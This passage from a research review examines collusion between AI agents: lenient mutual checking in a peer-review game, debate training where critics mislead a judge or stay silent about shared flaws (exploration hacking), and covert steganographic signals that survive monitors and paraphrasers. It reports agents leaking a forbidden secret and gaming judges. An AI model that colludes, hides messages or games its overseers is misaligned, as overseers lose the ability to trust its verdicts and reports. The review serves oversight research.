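The behaviour these papers call collusion is mostly two agents checking each other leniently. The reward adds up the two verdicts separately, so each agent gains by accepting, regardless of what its partner does, and neither needs a signal or a promise. The mixed pairs support this reading. An untrained agent whose trained partner almost always rejected its work still accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, close to the usual 72.5%.

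In 9 of the 30 saved DeepSeek and Gemini records, collusion began when one agent explicitly proposed it in a message. For example, a Gemini agent suggested accepting whenever the conclusions seemed reasonable. None of the 15 GPT-6-Luna records contained such a proposal. An overseer who read the messages could have seen these agreements, because the agents wrote them in plain language.

The agents didn't hide what they were doing from an auditor either. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono had an auditor ask each agent whether the complete log had arrived. If an agent truthfully answered "no", its partner lost 10 points. Agents from colluding pairs had accepted in 50 of 60 verdicts, and they answered the auditor truthfully all 60 times.

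Agents from colluding pairs could still check work. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, they accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models. Cahyono considers the first acceptances a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody could satisfy, and thinks the real problem is that they continued afterwards. The game also allows only two verdicts, so an agent that can't check a piece of work has to either reject work that is probably fine or approve work it hasn't verified.

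In Luo and colleagues' constrained condition, an overseer who relied on the untrained agents' approval would have done no better than by accepting all the work unread. The agents accepted 145 of 200 pieces of work, including 21 of the 26 faulty ones. Of the pieces they accepted, 124 (86%) were correct, compared with 174 (87%) of all 200.

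## Do two debaters played by one model collude against the judge?

In the peer-review game, each agent earned a higher reward by accepting its partner's work unverified. In debate, two copies of a model instead argue against each other, and a judge picks the winner. The reward is zero-sum, so the copies cannot both gain from misleading the judge. The experiments so far fit that prediction, but they have exposed a different problem, in which one debater learns to win by misleading the judge.

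### Debate as a training method

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for questions that a human judge cannot answer unaided. Two debaters see a question and each give an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each debater for winning. Once the model is deployed, a developer can use its answer without running the debate.

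A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. If Alice claims that a long proof is correct, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong. Alice defends that step by breaking it into smaller ones, Bob picks one of those, and so on until the judge can check what is left. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, each debater does best by telling the truth, because any false statement gives the opponent a way to win. They also proved that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only moderate memory but may take an enormous amount of time.

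Sharing weights was part of the original design. A debater much stronger than its opponent could tell lies that the opponent cannot refute, and using the same weights for both keeps them evenly matched. Irving and colleagues suggested giving each debater access to the other's internal activity, so that it could easily spot an intentional lie. In a debate, the similarity of two copies should help each expose the other's lies, although it is a reason to worry when one copy generates answers and the other checks them.

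### Why a zero-sum reward leaves nothing to share

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a generator solves a mathematics problem and a critic comments on the solution. A weaker model, the judge, votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes go to the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. In general, the generator earns r and the critic earns 1 − r, so the total is always 1 and the roles can't raise it by colluding. A strictly zero-sum reward would be r and −r, but adding a constant doesn't change either role's incentives.

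Repeating the game doesn't help the debaters either, because they can gain reward only from each other. If they agree to take turns winning, each averages 0.5, the same as in a fair contest between equals, and whichever is due to lose does better by breaking the deal. Irving and colleagues conclude that remembering past debates doesn't change optimal play. By contrast, two shops that compete every day can both profit from high prices at their customers' expense, and the threat of a future price war can keep them from undercutting each other. Private conventions like those in Hanabi don't help debaters, since a hint that helps one debater reduces the reward of the debater who gives it.

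*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) formalizes the game. One debater's payoff is the probability that a verifier accepts a statement, and the other's is one minus that probability. If the statement is true and a suitable debate protocol exists, the debater arguing for it has a strategy that secures a high expected payoff whatever its opponent does.

Rewards that always add up to 1 might seem to teach a shared policy nothing. That would be the case if the trainer gave both debaters the total, because every attempt would get the same score and there would be nothing to compare. Instead, the trainer can compare each role's scores only with other scores for that role. A debate that gives one debater the advantage A then gives the other −A. Let s₁ and s₂ be the gradients that make the first and second debater's text more probable. If the trainer updates both roles on the same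 debate, the shared weights move in the direction:

A(s₁ − s₂)

The update makes the winner's arguments more probable in the winner's role and the loser's arguments less probable in the loser's role. These two changes don't generally cancel, because they apply to different text written under different prompts.

The minus sign also reverses one effect of sharing weights. Under a joint reward, the two roles' updates strengthen each other when their gradients point the same way. In debate, gradients that point the same way slow learning, because the log-probability of the first debater's text changes by about ηA(‖s₁‖² − s₁ · s₂). Kenton and colleagues suspect that shared weights made their two roles interfere with each other's learning, although they didn't compare this with separate weights.

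### What breaks the zero sum

The argument fails if the total reward can vary. In the following example, with invented numbers, both debaters have relied on the same false lemma, and each can either explain the flaw to the judge or stay silent. If neither or both explain it, each wins half the time. If only one does, that debater wins 80% of the time. The last two columns subtract a length penalty from any debater who writes the extra text needed to explain the flaw. Each cell gives Alice's average reward and then Bob's:

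| Who explains the flaw | No penalty | Penalty of 0.2 | Penalty of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Only Alice | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| Both | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Without a penalty, Alice and Bob each do better by explaining the flaw, whatever the other does. With a penalty of 0.4, each does better by staying silent, so the judge never hears about the lemma. The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each debater still gains by explaining the flaw but both would be better off if neither did. Debaters who remember earlier debates could sustain an agreement to stay silent here, because the result about repeated play holds only for zero-sum games.

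In the middle column, the result also depends on how the trainer assigns credit. If the trainer computes a separate advantage for each role, Alice gets 0.6 for speaking and 0.5 for silence, so training reinforces speaking. If both roles receive the total reward, each gets 1.0 when both stay silent, 0.8 when one explains and 0.6 when both do, so training reinforces silence. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) similarly distinguishes debaters who optimise separate, opposed objectives from debaters who optimise together and can count as a single entity.

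Real training set-ups do include such terms. Kenton and colleagues subtract reward from critiques that exceed a word limit, and they replace a debater's whole reward with −1 if it breaks the required format. These penalties probably leave little room for collusion, because each role can avoid them without the other's help. A penalty on both debaters would be more dangerous. If the overseer subtracted 0.4 from each debater's reward whenever a lie was discovered, Alice would earn 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for exposing the lemma, so she would do better to keep quiet.

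If a draw gives each debater 0.5, the total reward stays at 1. If it gave each of them 0.6, they would both gain by never disagreeing. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debates that allowed draws did no better than training a generator without a critic. They don't report how they scored draws or whether the debaters used them to avoid conflict, so this result isn't evidence of collusion.

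Mixed rewards can remove the opposition between debaters. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly, but pointed out that the two could then collude by telling mutually consistent lies. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reports that competing debaters invented evidence and used an overconfident tone to mislead the judge. It proposes cooperative debate instead, in which each debater's goal is to reduce uncertainty about the correct answer and a program checks that their quotations match the source exactly. If the reward is based on known answers, the debaters gain nothing by agreeing on a lie. Without known answers, a trainer would have to reward whatever the judge finds informative, and the debaters would again share an interest in misleading the judge.

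The argument also depends on the judge being able to recognise a good refutation. If the judge cannot follow the explanation of the false lemma, and exposing it therefore wins only half the time, a debater loses nothing by staying silent, even under a zero-sum reward.

### Debaters trained to win

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first positive result from training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Two copies of Llama 3 8B debated questions about short stories, each defending a different answer. The judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's final confidence in its answer.

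Over training, the model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy also rose, by 4 percentage points, although nobody had trained the debaters on the correct answers. Training a model to persuade the same judge without an opponent did not improve the judge's accuracy. If the debaters had learned to collude against the judge, we would expect its accuracy to fall.

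However, this is only a weak test for collusion. The debaters had to defend different answers, so they could not agree on a false one. They also did little to refute each other. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two sets of speeches, each written without access to the other. Debaters who had secretly agreed not to attack each other's arguments would have produced a similar result.

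In a smaller experiment from 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, the debaters could choose their own answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both generator and critic on competition mathematics, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. Over training, the share of correct solutions rose to a level between that of a generator trained to persuade the judge without a critic and that of one trained on the correct answers. Meanwhile, the judge got worse and rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly, even correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

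During the early agreement, the critic was exploiting the judge at the generator's expense. Each false rejection moved reward from the generator to the critic, and the generator got nothing in return, so the agreement was not collusion, although it might look like it.

The generator could improve despite the bad verdicts because training compares its attempts with one another. If the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn four times as much reward on average, so training favours them.

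These results come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the version without a critic. With a stronger judge, the critic learned the same kind of attack, but more slowly.

Kenton and colleagues' experiment was larger and used harder problems. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both generator and critic, and a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, because it had learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed near that level. A generator trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

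The most direct evidence about collusion in this experiment is how often the critic conceded. A critic that cooperated with the generator would let wrong solutions pass. The critic conceded often at the start of training but rarely by the end, even though its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, because it was rewarded only for opposing them. The zero-sum reward therefore removed honest agreement as well as any chance of collusive agreement.

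Kenton and colleagues also prompted both roles to mislead a weakened judge. They told the generator to give wrong answers and the critic to help the judge reach the wrong verdict. At first the generator followed its instruction, and the critic often overlooked the generator's obvious errors. Reinforcement learning then undid this cooperation. The generator went back to solving the problems and reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debates with the same judge, although the judge's verdicts were worse because the critic kept inventing errors. The instructions appeared only in the prompt, and the researchers describe this as a fairly mild test. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if training had built the intention to cooperate into the weights.

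A critic's false attacks did more damage in one experiment than in the other. Kenton and colleagues reduced the damage by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. They think debate training teaches debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. But a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error, so the limit could keep a flaw from the judge even if the debaters don't collude.

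Some false attacks may be acceptable if only the generator's answer matters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They throw the critiques away after training, so they mostly don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the generator's answers are correct. An overseer who relies on the judge's verdicts after training would need a more honest critic.

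### Does the critic need training?

A critic that never trains with the generator cannot learn to collude with it, so it matters whether a fixed critic works as well as one trained with the generator. The evidence conflicts. Kenton and colleagues found that debates with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, and they concluded that training both roles together is essential. The research group Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from improving the critic. Its researchers sampled many solutions and critiques from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selected those that scored best for the generator and for the critic, without training any models.

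On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone yielded more convincing but less accurate solutions. Adding a critique for the judge to read corrected this, and selecting the strongest critique made no measurable difference beyond that. But the study used only 28 questions, and selection cannot teach a generator tricks that work across many problems. A generator trained for long enough against a fixed critic might learn to evade it.

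Even before any training, a copy of the generator can be a useful critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) used the same model to write an answer and to review it, and left the critic free to agree with the answer. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the judge did better with the critic than with only the generator's defence. The gain was 14 to 16 percentage points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect answers equally, and it came mainly from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was little better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge often summarised objections instead of checking them.

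### A flaw that neither debater mentions

Suppose both debaters notice the false lemma and neither mentions it. Under a zero-sum reward, Alice would do better by exposing it, and training should reinforce that as soon as she tries. But if neither debater ever tries, training has nothing to reinforce and the silence can persist. Researchers call this exploration hacking if the model avoids a well-rewarded behaviour to keep training from reinforcing it.

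Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) address this problem for the UK AI Security Institute in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Their argument requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters are not giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. If both debaters are keeping quiet about a flaw, each could earn more reward by pointing it out. Evidence that no untried strategy would earn much more reward therefore counts against this kind of collusion, without anyone having to establish what the debaters intend.

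One way to look for this evidence is to freeze Alice's weights and keep training Bob against her. If Bob's average reward jumps from 0.5 to 0.8, the two had been leaving reward unclaimed. If it barely moves, there was probably little to gain, unless Bob is still holding back. Buhl and colleagues also suggest drawing many responses from a trusted model and measuring how well the best of them score. That avoids relying on Bob, but shows only what the trusted model can find. They offer several other ideas, but say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, which they call a major gap.

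A limit on average gains is also weak evidence against rare flaws. If the false lemma comes up in one debate in a thousand, exposing it raises Alice's average reward by only 0.3 / 1,000 = 0.0003, which no realistic test would detect. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict their argument to settings where a small share of errors does little harm.

The guarantee also depends on how good the judge is. In the 2026 experiments, critics earned much extra reward by attacking correct solutions. More exploration would have produced better attacks on the judge as well as better refutations. Buhl and colleagues likewise note that exploration is much more useful when the reward is trustworthy.

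Further training of Bob may also fail to expose a mistake that both copies share, because a debater who believes the false lemma sees no error to point out.

Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested in 2026 whether debaters could hold back together during training. Learning slowed on the affected topics, but the researchers ruled out successful collusion as the cause because the debaters agreed less often on those topics and the judge tended to penalise them for holding back.

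The zero-sum argument doesn't cover collusion with the judge. Buhl and colleagues assume that a model will stand in for the human judge in most debates, and they recognise that it might collude with the debaters by misrepresenting human judgement. They propose arguing that the judge model is unable to deceive in this way, but they are unsure whether that argument will work for a sufficiently capable judge.

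The argument also covers only the game's reward. If both copies already have a goal outside the game, such as getting a flawed piece of research approved, they may give up some wins to achieve it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton agree that models which are already misaligned could easily collude in a debate. They expect debate training to work because it starts with models that don't yet collude and then "locally precludes collusion", as each update rewards a debater for beating its opponent. On this view, debate training is better at preventing collusion than at removing it from a model that has already learned it elsewhere.

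## Do hidden messages arise in training, and does paraphrasing stop them?

A covert signal helps the roles only when they share a reward and an overseer reads their messages and acts on them. The agents in the peer-review game broke their rule in plain language, and debaters under a zero-sum reward gain nothing by helping each other. Three claims about covert signals are easy to confuse: a model can hide a message when prompted to, training can teach hiding when the reward favors it, and hiding arises when nobody intended it. Only unintended hiding would show that a joint reward is dangerous by itself. Evidence on prompted and rewarded hiding still matters because training cannot reinforce behavior a model never produces.

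### Two image networks that hid a photograph in a map

The clearest early case of unintended hiding involved images. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a method for translating between two kinds of picture. One network, F, turned aerial photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into aerial photographs. Two more networks judged whether the results looked like real maps and real photographs. F and G also shared a loss for the round trip, where x is a photograph and y is a map:

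‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The first term is small when a photograph converted to a map and back comes out unchanged. An ordinary map makes this impossible, because many photographs correspond to the same map. For example, a map doesn't show what is on a roof. Yet the trained networks recovered such details. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstructed photograph, although the roof was solid grey in the map.

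F had stored the missing details in variations too faint for a person to see. Random noise of about 1% of the brightness range was enough to disrupt the reconstruction almost completely. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction.

This case has all the parts of a covert signal. F was the sender and G the receiver, the round-trip loss acted as a joint reward, and the judging networks pushed F to keep its maps looking ordinary. The signal didn't depend on shared weights, since F and G had separate ones. As training went on, G needed smaller and smaller changes to a map to produce a chosen photograph, which Chu and colleagues interpret as G learning to cooperate.

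Hidden signals are harder for language models to learn than for image networks. An image network's output is a grid of numbers, so the trainer can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the receiver's result and adjust the sender accordingly. With text, the trainer usually has only a score for the whole attempt, so a signal has to start by chance, as in the one-bit example.

### Hiding a message on request

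Current language models can hide short messages when a prompt tells them to. Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues tested both prompting and training in *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*. According to their post of the same title, commercial models hid 24-bit messages with up to 65% accuracy, and most went undetected. Open models trained for this hid 4-bit messages with up to 60% accuracy.

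Newer models hide messages better under some conditions. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) gave eight leading models a hiding scheme, two worked examples and a list of ten values to hide in an ordinary answer. With several combinations of model and scheme, the model hid the values accurately and a separate model acting as a monitor rated the answers as unsuspicious.

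Most studies measure success by whether the receiver recovers the message, which can understate the sender's ability. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (*Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, 2026) collected 7,200 responses in which three small commercial models tried to hide a message. In 168 of them, a program could reconstruct a message that the receiving model had missed.

Receivers also differed greatly in how many messages they recovered. Given the same 158 texts, 153 of them written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. On a sample of 72 texts by Gemini, Claude recovered 5 messages at first and 57 once the researchers explained how to extract them. Its main difficulty was therefore working out how Gemini had stored the messages, and it could read most of them despite having different weights.

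Even the best receiver, Gemini, usually missed small changes to a hidden message. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character, Gemini still gave the original message in 44 of 58 cases, presumably because it guessed the more likely word. When they replaced the whole message, it gave the new one in 48 of 49 cases.

In all these experiments, the sender was prompted to hide a message and the receiver knew what to look for. A generator would have to learn to hide messages, and a checker would have to learn what to look for, without either being told.

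### When the reward pays for hiding

Models easily learn to hide messages if they are rewarded directly for it. Schulz and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, to hide a short series of values in its answers to mathematics questions. The reward was the share of values that a program could decode, reduced if a monitor found the answer suspicious. Decoding accuracy was almost perfect within about a hundred steps.

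In another version, the model designed its own scheme, and a copy of the model decoded the result using only the text and a description of the scheme. The model learned this quickly too, so two copies of one model can be trained to exchange hidden messages. But this training directly rewarded hiding messages and described the scheme in the receiver's prompt, whereas a joint reward for a generator and checker does neither.

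Mathew, Matthews and colleagues came closer to that situation in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024, published 2025). One language model sent messages to another, and the pair's reward depended on their performance on a task. They could do better if the sender passed on information it was supposed to leave out, but a monitor discouraged it from doing so openly. Hiding the information could therefore help the pair earn the reward, although they were not rewarded for hiding it as such.

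Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) used two kinds of training in *Despite Instructions*. One was ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates weights by following gradients. The other kept the weights frozen, while separate learner models read batches of labelled results and rewrote the sender's and receiver's instructions. Covert signals emerged under both, and they could survive both a monitor that read the messages and a paraphraser that reworded them.

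Under a shared policy, an update to one role can alter the other. That could not have happened in the frozen version, because no weights changed. Rewriting the instructions was enough to coordinate the two roles.

This is strong evidence that pressure to succeed at a task can produce covert signals. It doesn't show how common they would be in ordinary training, because the researchers built a task in which forbidden information was useful. A joint reward creates no pressure to signal covertly when the generator has nothing useful to tell its checker in secret.

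### A secret that leaked despite instructions

Dineen and colleagues gave the models less help than earlier experiments had. In their game, a sender and a receiver protect a computer network over 60 rounds. Each round, the sender learns which of four connections is malicious. It must keep this confidential and write a summary of a public report that contains no information about it. The receiver reads the summary and chooses a connection to block. Both then learn whether the choice was right, and the team scores a point if it was.

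The agents start without a code and have no chance to agree on one. Their weights never change, but each remembers earlier rounds. A monitor sees the report and the summary and blocks anything that the report doesn't support or that seems to disclose the secret.

With GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, the receiver's accuracy rose from about 25%, which is chance, to 98.8% across ten games. The monitor approved every summary in the final test. A receiver that read the same summaries but had not played the earlier rounds scored 26.2%, so the pair had built a private convention through trial and error. When the researchers swapped in a summary written for a different connection, the receiver chose that connection in all 160 tests.

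The researchers told the sender to keep the secret and did not ask any agent to communicate covertly. But leaking the secret raised the team score, so the researchers had again created a conflict between the reward and the rule. The experiment shows that capable models may resolve such a conflict by developing a covert signal.

A simpler game shows how shared expectations can help or hinder a convention as it begins. In one version, the sender chose among four fixed sentences about the weather, which copies of Sol already agreed on how to order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. If the sender's assigned code followed that order, a new receiver understood every message without practice. If the code conflicted with it, the receiver got every message wrong at first, but feedback corrected this by the eighth round.

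In the network game, where Sol was always the receiver, success depended heavily on the sender. Terra, another GPT-5.6 model, reached 96.2%, so the sender and receiver didn't need identical weights. Claude Opus 5 averaged 36.9% and established a signal in three of ten games. GPT-5.6 Luna stayed near chance. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 3.8%, mainly because the monitor rejected 90% of its final summaries, and rejected summaries counted as failures.

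These conventions existed only in the agents' memories. A generator and a checker in training usually start each problem with an empty context, so such a convention would disappear between problems. Gradient updates could store one in the weights, where it would carry over to later problems, but Dineen and colleagues didn't train any weights.

### Does ordinary training pressure suffice?

Some evidence comes from models that communicate only with themselves. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and later tokens depend on this text. If a model disguises an intermediate result in its reasoning for later use, it is both the sender and the receiver of a hidden message.

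A developer who penalises reasoning that looks bad might unintentionally give a model a reason to disguise it. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, tested this by rewarding correct answers and penalising forbidden words. In one task, a small Qwen model tracked a coin through a series of flips, and the penalty applied to the words it normally used for the coin's two sides. In successful runs, the model stopped using those words but kept recording the coin's state, and reached 98% accuracy.

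To test whether the model relied on what it wrote, the researchers began its reasoning with a fixed record of the coin's state, regardless of the true state. Accuracy fell to about 55%, close to guessing. With a neutral opening that contained no such record, accuracy stayed at 98%. In a separate task about characters in stories, another model learned to avoid the characters' names, and it also avoided names that had not appeared in training.

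The result has two limits. Only one of the three final coin-flip runs succeeded within six hours. The monitor was also a program that searched for particular strings. The pressure led to a substitute vocabulary that only had to avoid those strings, so a person reading the text might easily have understood it.

Something similar can happen between agents without any penalty. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes work in which agents that started with human language drifted away from it once training rewarded only their success at a task. Preventing this required extra constraints on grammar and meaning. Drifted text may be hard to understand, but its strangeness warns the overseer, which a good covert signal would not do.

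Schulz and colleagues distinguish three abilities that such studies can conflate: hiding a message the model already has, reasoning in an openly strange format, and carrying out new reasoning inside text that looks innocent. They found the third much harder to teach. Under reinforcement learning with a supplied scheme, hidden reasoning reached only 69% accuracy after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on correct examples worked for some models, but it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as training them to hide a given message.

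The one exception was a puzzle about packing items, where an answer contains many arbitrary choices. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned hidden reasoning on this puzzle in about twenty steps when every hidden intermediate result was rewarded. When the reward depended only on the final result, the same model did no better than guessing, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30. The prompt still supplied the scheme. This suggests that difficulty depends on the task and that larger models may need less guidance.

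The latest measurements suggest that current models are bad at most hidden reasoning, and Schulz and colleagues report that nobody has yet observed it in a production model. But models now readily learn to send short hidden messages, so covert signals are still a concern. A generator that knows which errors are safe to approve only needs to pass one bit to the checker.

Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* tested whether a model that had gone through ordinary training hid information in the wording of its reasoning. Researchers took 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had another model reword them. They then trained one copy of the base model on the original texts and another on the reworded ones. The second copy should have done worse if the original wording carried information the model needed, but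 the two scored almost the same on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

That is fairly good evidence that ordinary training on mathematics had not made this model depend on hidden information. But the model was reasoning alone, and a model that can reason openly has little to gain from hiding information. A generator and checker under a joint reward may have more to gain if their overseer punishes open signals. No experiment described here trained such a pair with gradients and then tested for a covert signal.

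### What rewording can remove

The paraphrasing defence puts another model between the roles to rewrite the generator's message in different words, and the checker sees only the rewritten version. Rewriting should destroy a signal that depends on the choice between two wordings with the same meaning. However, the paraphraser must keep the meaning, so a signal that depends on what the generator chose to mention will survive.

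Paraphrasing can remove information hidden in a message's wording but leave information hidden in its content. Suppose a generator writes a proof with ten places where either of two wordings is equally natural, and illustrates a lemma with one of four equally suitable examples. The wordings can hide up to 10 bits, and the choice of example can hide up to log₂ 4 = 2 more. An ideal paraphraser chooses its wordings without regard to the original ones, which removes the 10 bits, but it keeps the example, so up to 2 hidden bits remain.

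A real paraphraser may leave traces of the original wording. Suppose that each of the ten choices survives with probability 0.6, where an ideal paraphraser would give 0.5. The capacity of one choice is then:

1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.03 bits

Together the ten carry about 0.3 bits, so even this imperfect paraphraser removes 97% of what the wording could convey. The main problem is now the 2 bits in the example.

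*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) gives the general version of this limit. Let Y be the private information, Z the original message, M its meaning, Π(Z) the paraphrase and X the context that everyone knows. If the paraphraser works only from the meaning and never sees Y, then:

I(Y; Π(Z) | X) ≤ H(M | X)

The left side is how much the paraphrase can reveal about the private information. The right side is how uncertain the meaning is to someone who knows the context, which is 2 bits in the example. Better paraphrasing cannot lower the right side. An overseer can lower it only by giving the generator less choice about what to say, for instance by requiring a standard example for each lemma.

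For an ordinary proof, H(M | X) is probably far more than one bit, because a generator can often choose among several valid arguments. Paraphrasing therefore cannot guarantee that no signal reaches the checker. It can still make signals harder to learn, because the roles can no longer use the many small choices of wording to send them. It does not prevent lenient checking, which needs no signal, or correct mistaken beliefs that both roles share, as the experiments on self-preference showed.

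### How paraphrasing has fared in tests

Roger and Greenblatt (2023) made the first careful measurements in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They trained GPT-3.5 on examples that hid an intermediate result in an ordinary opening sentence. The model then gave answers that flattered the user's political views 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. In two of six training runs, it failed to learn the method.

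To test the defence, they used programs built around language models to hide random strings of bits in answers. GPT-3.5 rewrote each answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. The programs could do things that the models of the time probably could not have learned by themselves, so the researchers expected the test to overstate the danger. If the message has n bits and the decoder recovers it exactly in a fraction f of cases, their estimate of the capacity is:

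C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

After paraphrasing, almost every scheme carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Roger and Greenblatt concluded that this would make hidden reasoning mostly useless, because long reasoning needs many intermediate results. The limit offers less protection when a checker only chooses between "approve" and "reject", since one bit could decide the verdict.

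Dineen and colleagues tested paraphrasing on signals that the agents had developed themselves. Another copy of Sol reworded the summaries, using only the summary and the public report. The secret in their game has four possible values, so n is 2, and Roger and Greenblatt's formula can turn the receiver's accuracy into bits:

| Messages that the receiver saw | Accuracy | Approximate bits per message |
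|---|---|---|
| Original wording throughout | 98.8% | 1.9 |
| Original wording while learning, reworded in the final test | 45% | 0.1 |
| Reworded from the first round | 75% to 87.5% | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Guessing | 25% | 0 |

The formula assumes that wrong guesses contain no information, so the true figures could be somewhat higher.

Paraphrasing removed most of an established signal. But when the agents practised with the paraphraser in place, they learned to communicate through it. They learned more slowly, and all three pairs ended with lower scores than the matched pairs without a paraphraser, which reached 100%. Three games are a small sample. The paraphraser was also the same model as the two agents, so it may have preserved distinctions that another model would have lost.

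*Hidden in Plain Text* supports a similar conclusion, since agents optimised against paraphrasing could send signals that survived it. A paraphraser that works well on a finished model may therefore work less well during training. Whenever information gets through and raises the reward, training reinforces whatever carried it.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) points out that using a paraphraser during training still helps by discouraging private languages. If the generator's text drifts into something the paraphraser cannot understand, the rewrite loses the meaning and the reward falls. The paper also suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying the model with a very different one, in the hope that signals adapted to the first will fail with the second.

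*STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) describes a precedent from computer security, in which network defences change their rules over time to make it harder for a sender and receiver to learn how to get past them. Results from these defences depend on the details of network traffic and may not carry over to text. Results for text are also specific to the signal and the kind of rewriting tested.

In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that signals carried by patterns of reasoning survived standard paraphrasing better than signals carried by keywords. A paraphraser told which pattern to target still removed much of the reasoning-based signal. An overseer who already suspects a particular signal can therefore remove much more of it by targeting it than by general paraphrasing.

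Paraphrasing can also be used to test for hidden messages. If a pair of roles does much worse when the checker reads paraphrased messages, the original wording may have carried information the pair relied on. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) applies a measure based on this idea to single models. The measure gave consistent results across paraphrasing settings for a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to encode its reasoning. However, performance can also drop for reasons other than hidden messages, such as a bad paraphrase.

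### What rewording costs

In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, paraphrasing had little effect on the quality of mathematical explanations but lowered performance on general instructions by 8%. At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 reword GPT-4's answers raised the cost by only 5% but made each answer take about 50% longer. In a system that passes many messages between roles, this delay would recur with every paraphrased message.

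Roger and Greenblatt wanted a paraphraser too weak to recognise a hidden message and preserve it, but a weak model may not understand the text well enough to reword it correctly. In a computer program, for example, the order of two commands might carry a signal or might be essential, and only a model that understands the program can tell which. The problem grows as the gap in ability widens between the models that do the work and the models an overseer trusts.

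Even a strong paraphraser can change the facts in a message. In the experiment by Dineen and colleagues, for example, Sol rewrote some logs that were available as logs that someone was actively reviewing. The researchers identified 28 of the 160 rewrites where the original summary was fully supported by the report and the rewrite preserved its facts. Paraphrasing still reduced the receiver's correct answers on those 28 from 28 to 12, so the defence didn't work only by changing facts.

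Rewording a model's reasoning while it is still being written has another drawback. Anthropic found that asking the early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to divide its reasoning into blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%, before any paraphrasing. A generator and checker can avoid this loss of accuracy if the paraphraser rewords the proof only after it is complete.

But proofs are especially awkward to reword, because a small change can introduce an error or repair one. The checker would then judge a different proof from the one the generator wrote. An overseer could discard the original and apply the verdict only to the reworded version, but the generator's reward would then depend partly on the paraphraser's changes.

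## Do separate weights or separate rewards prevent collusion?

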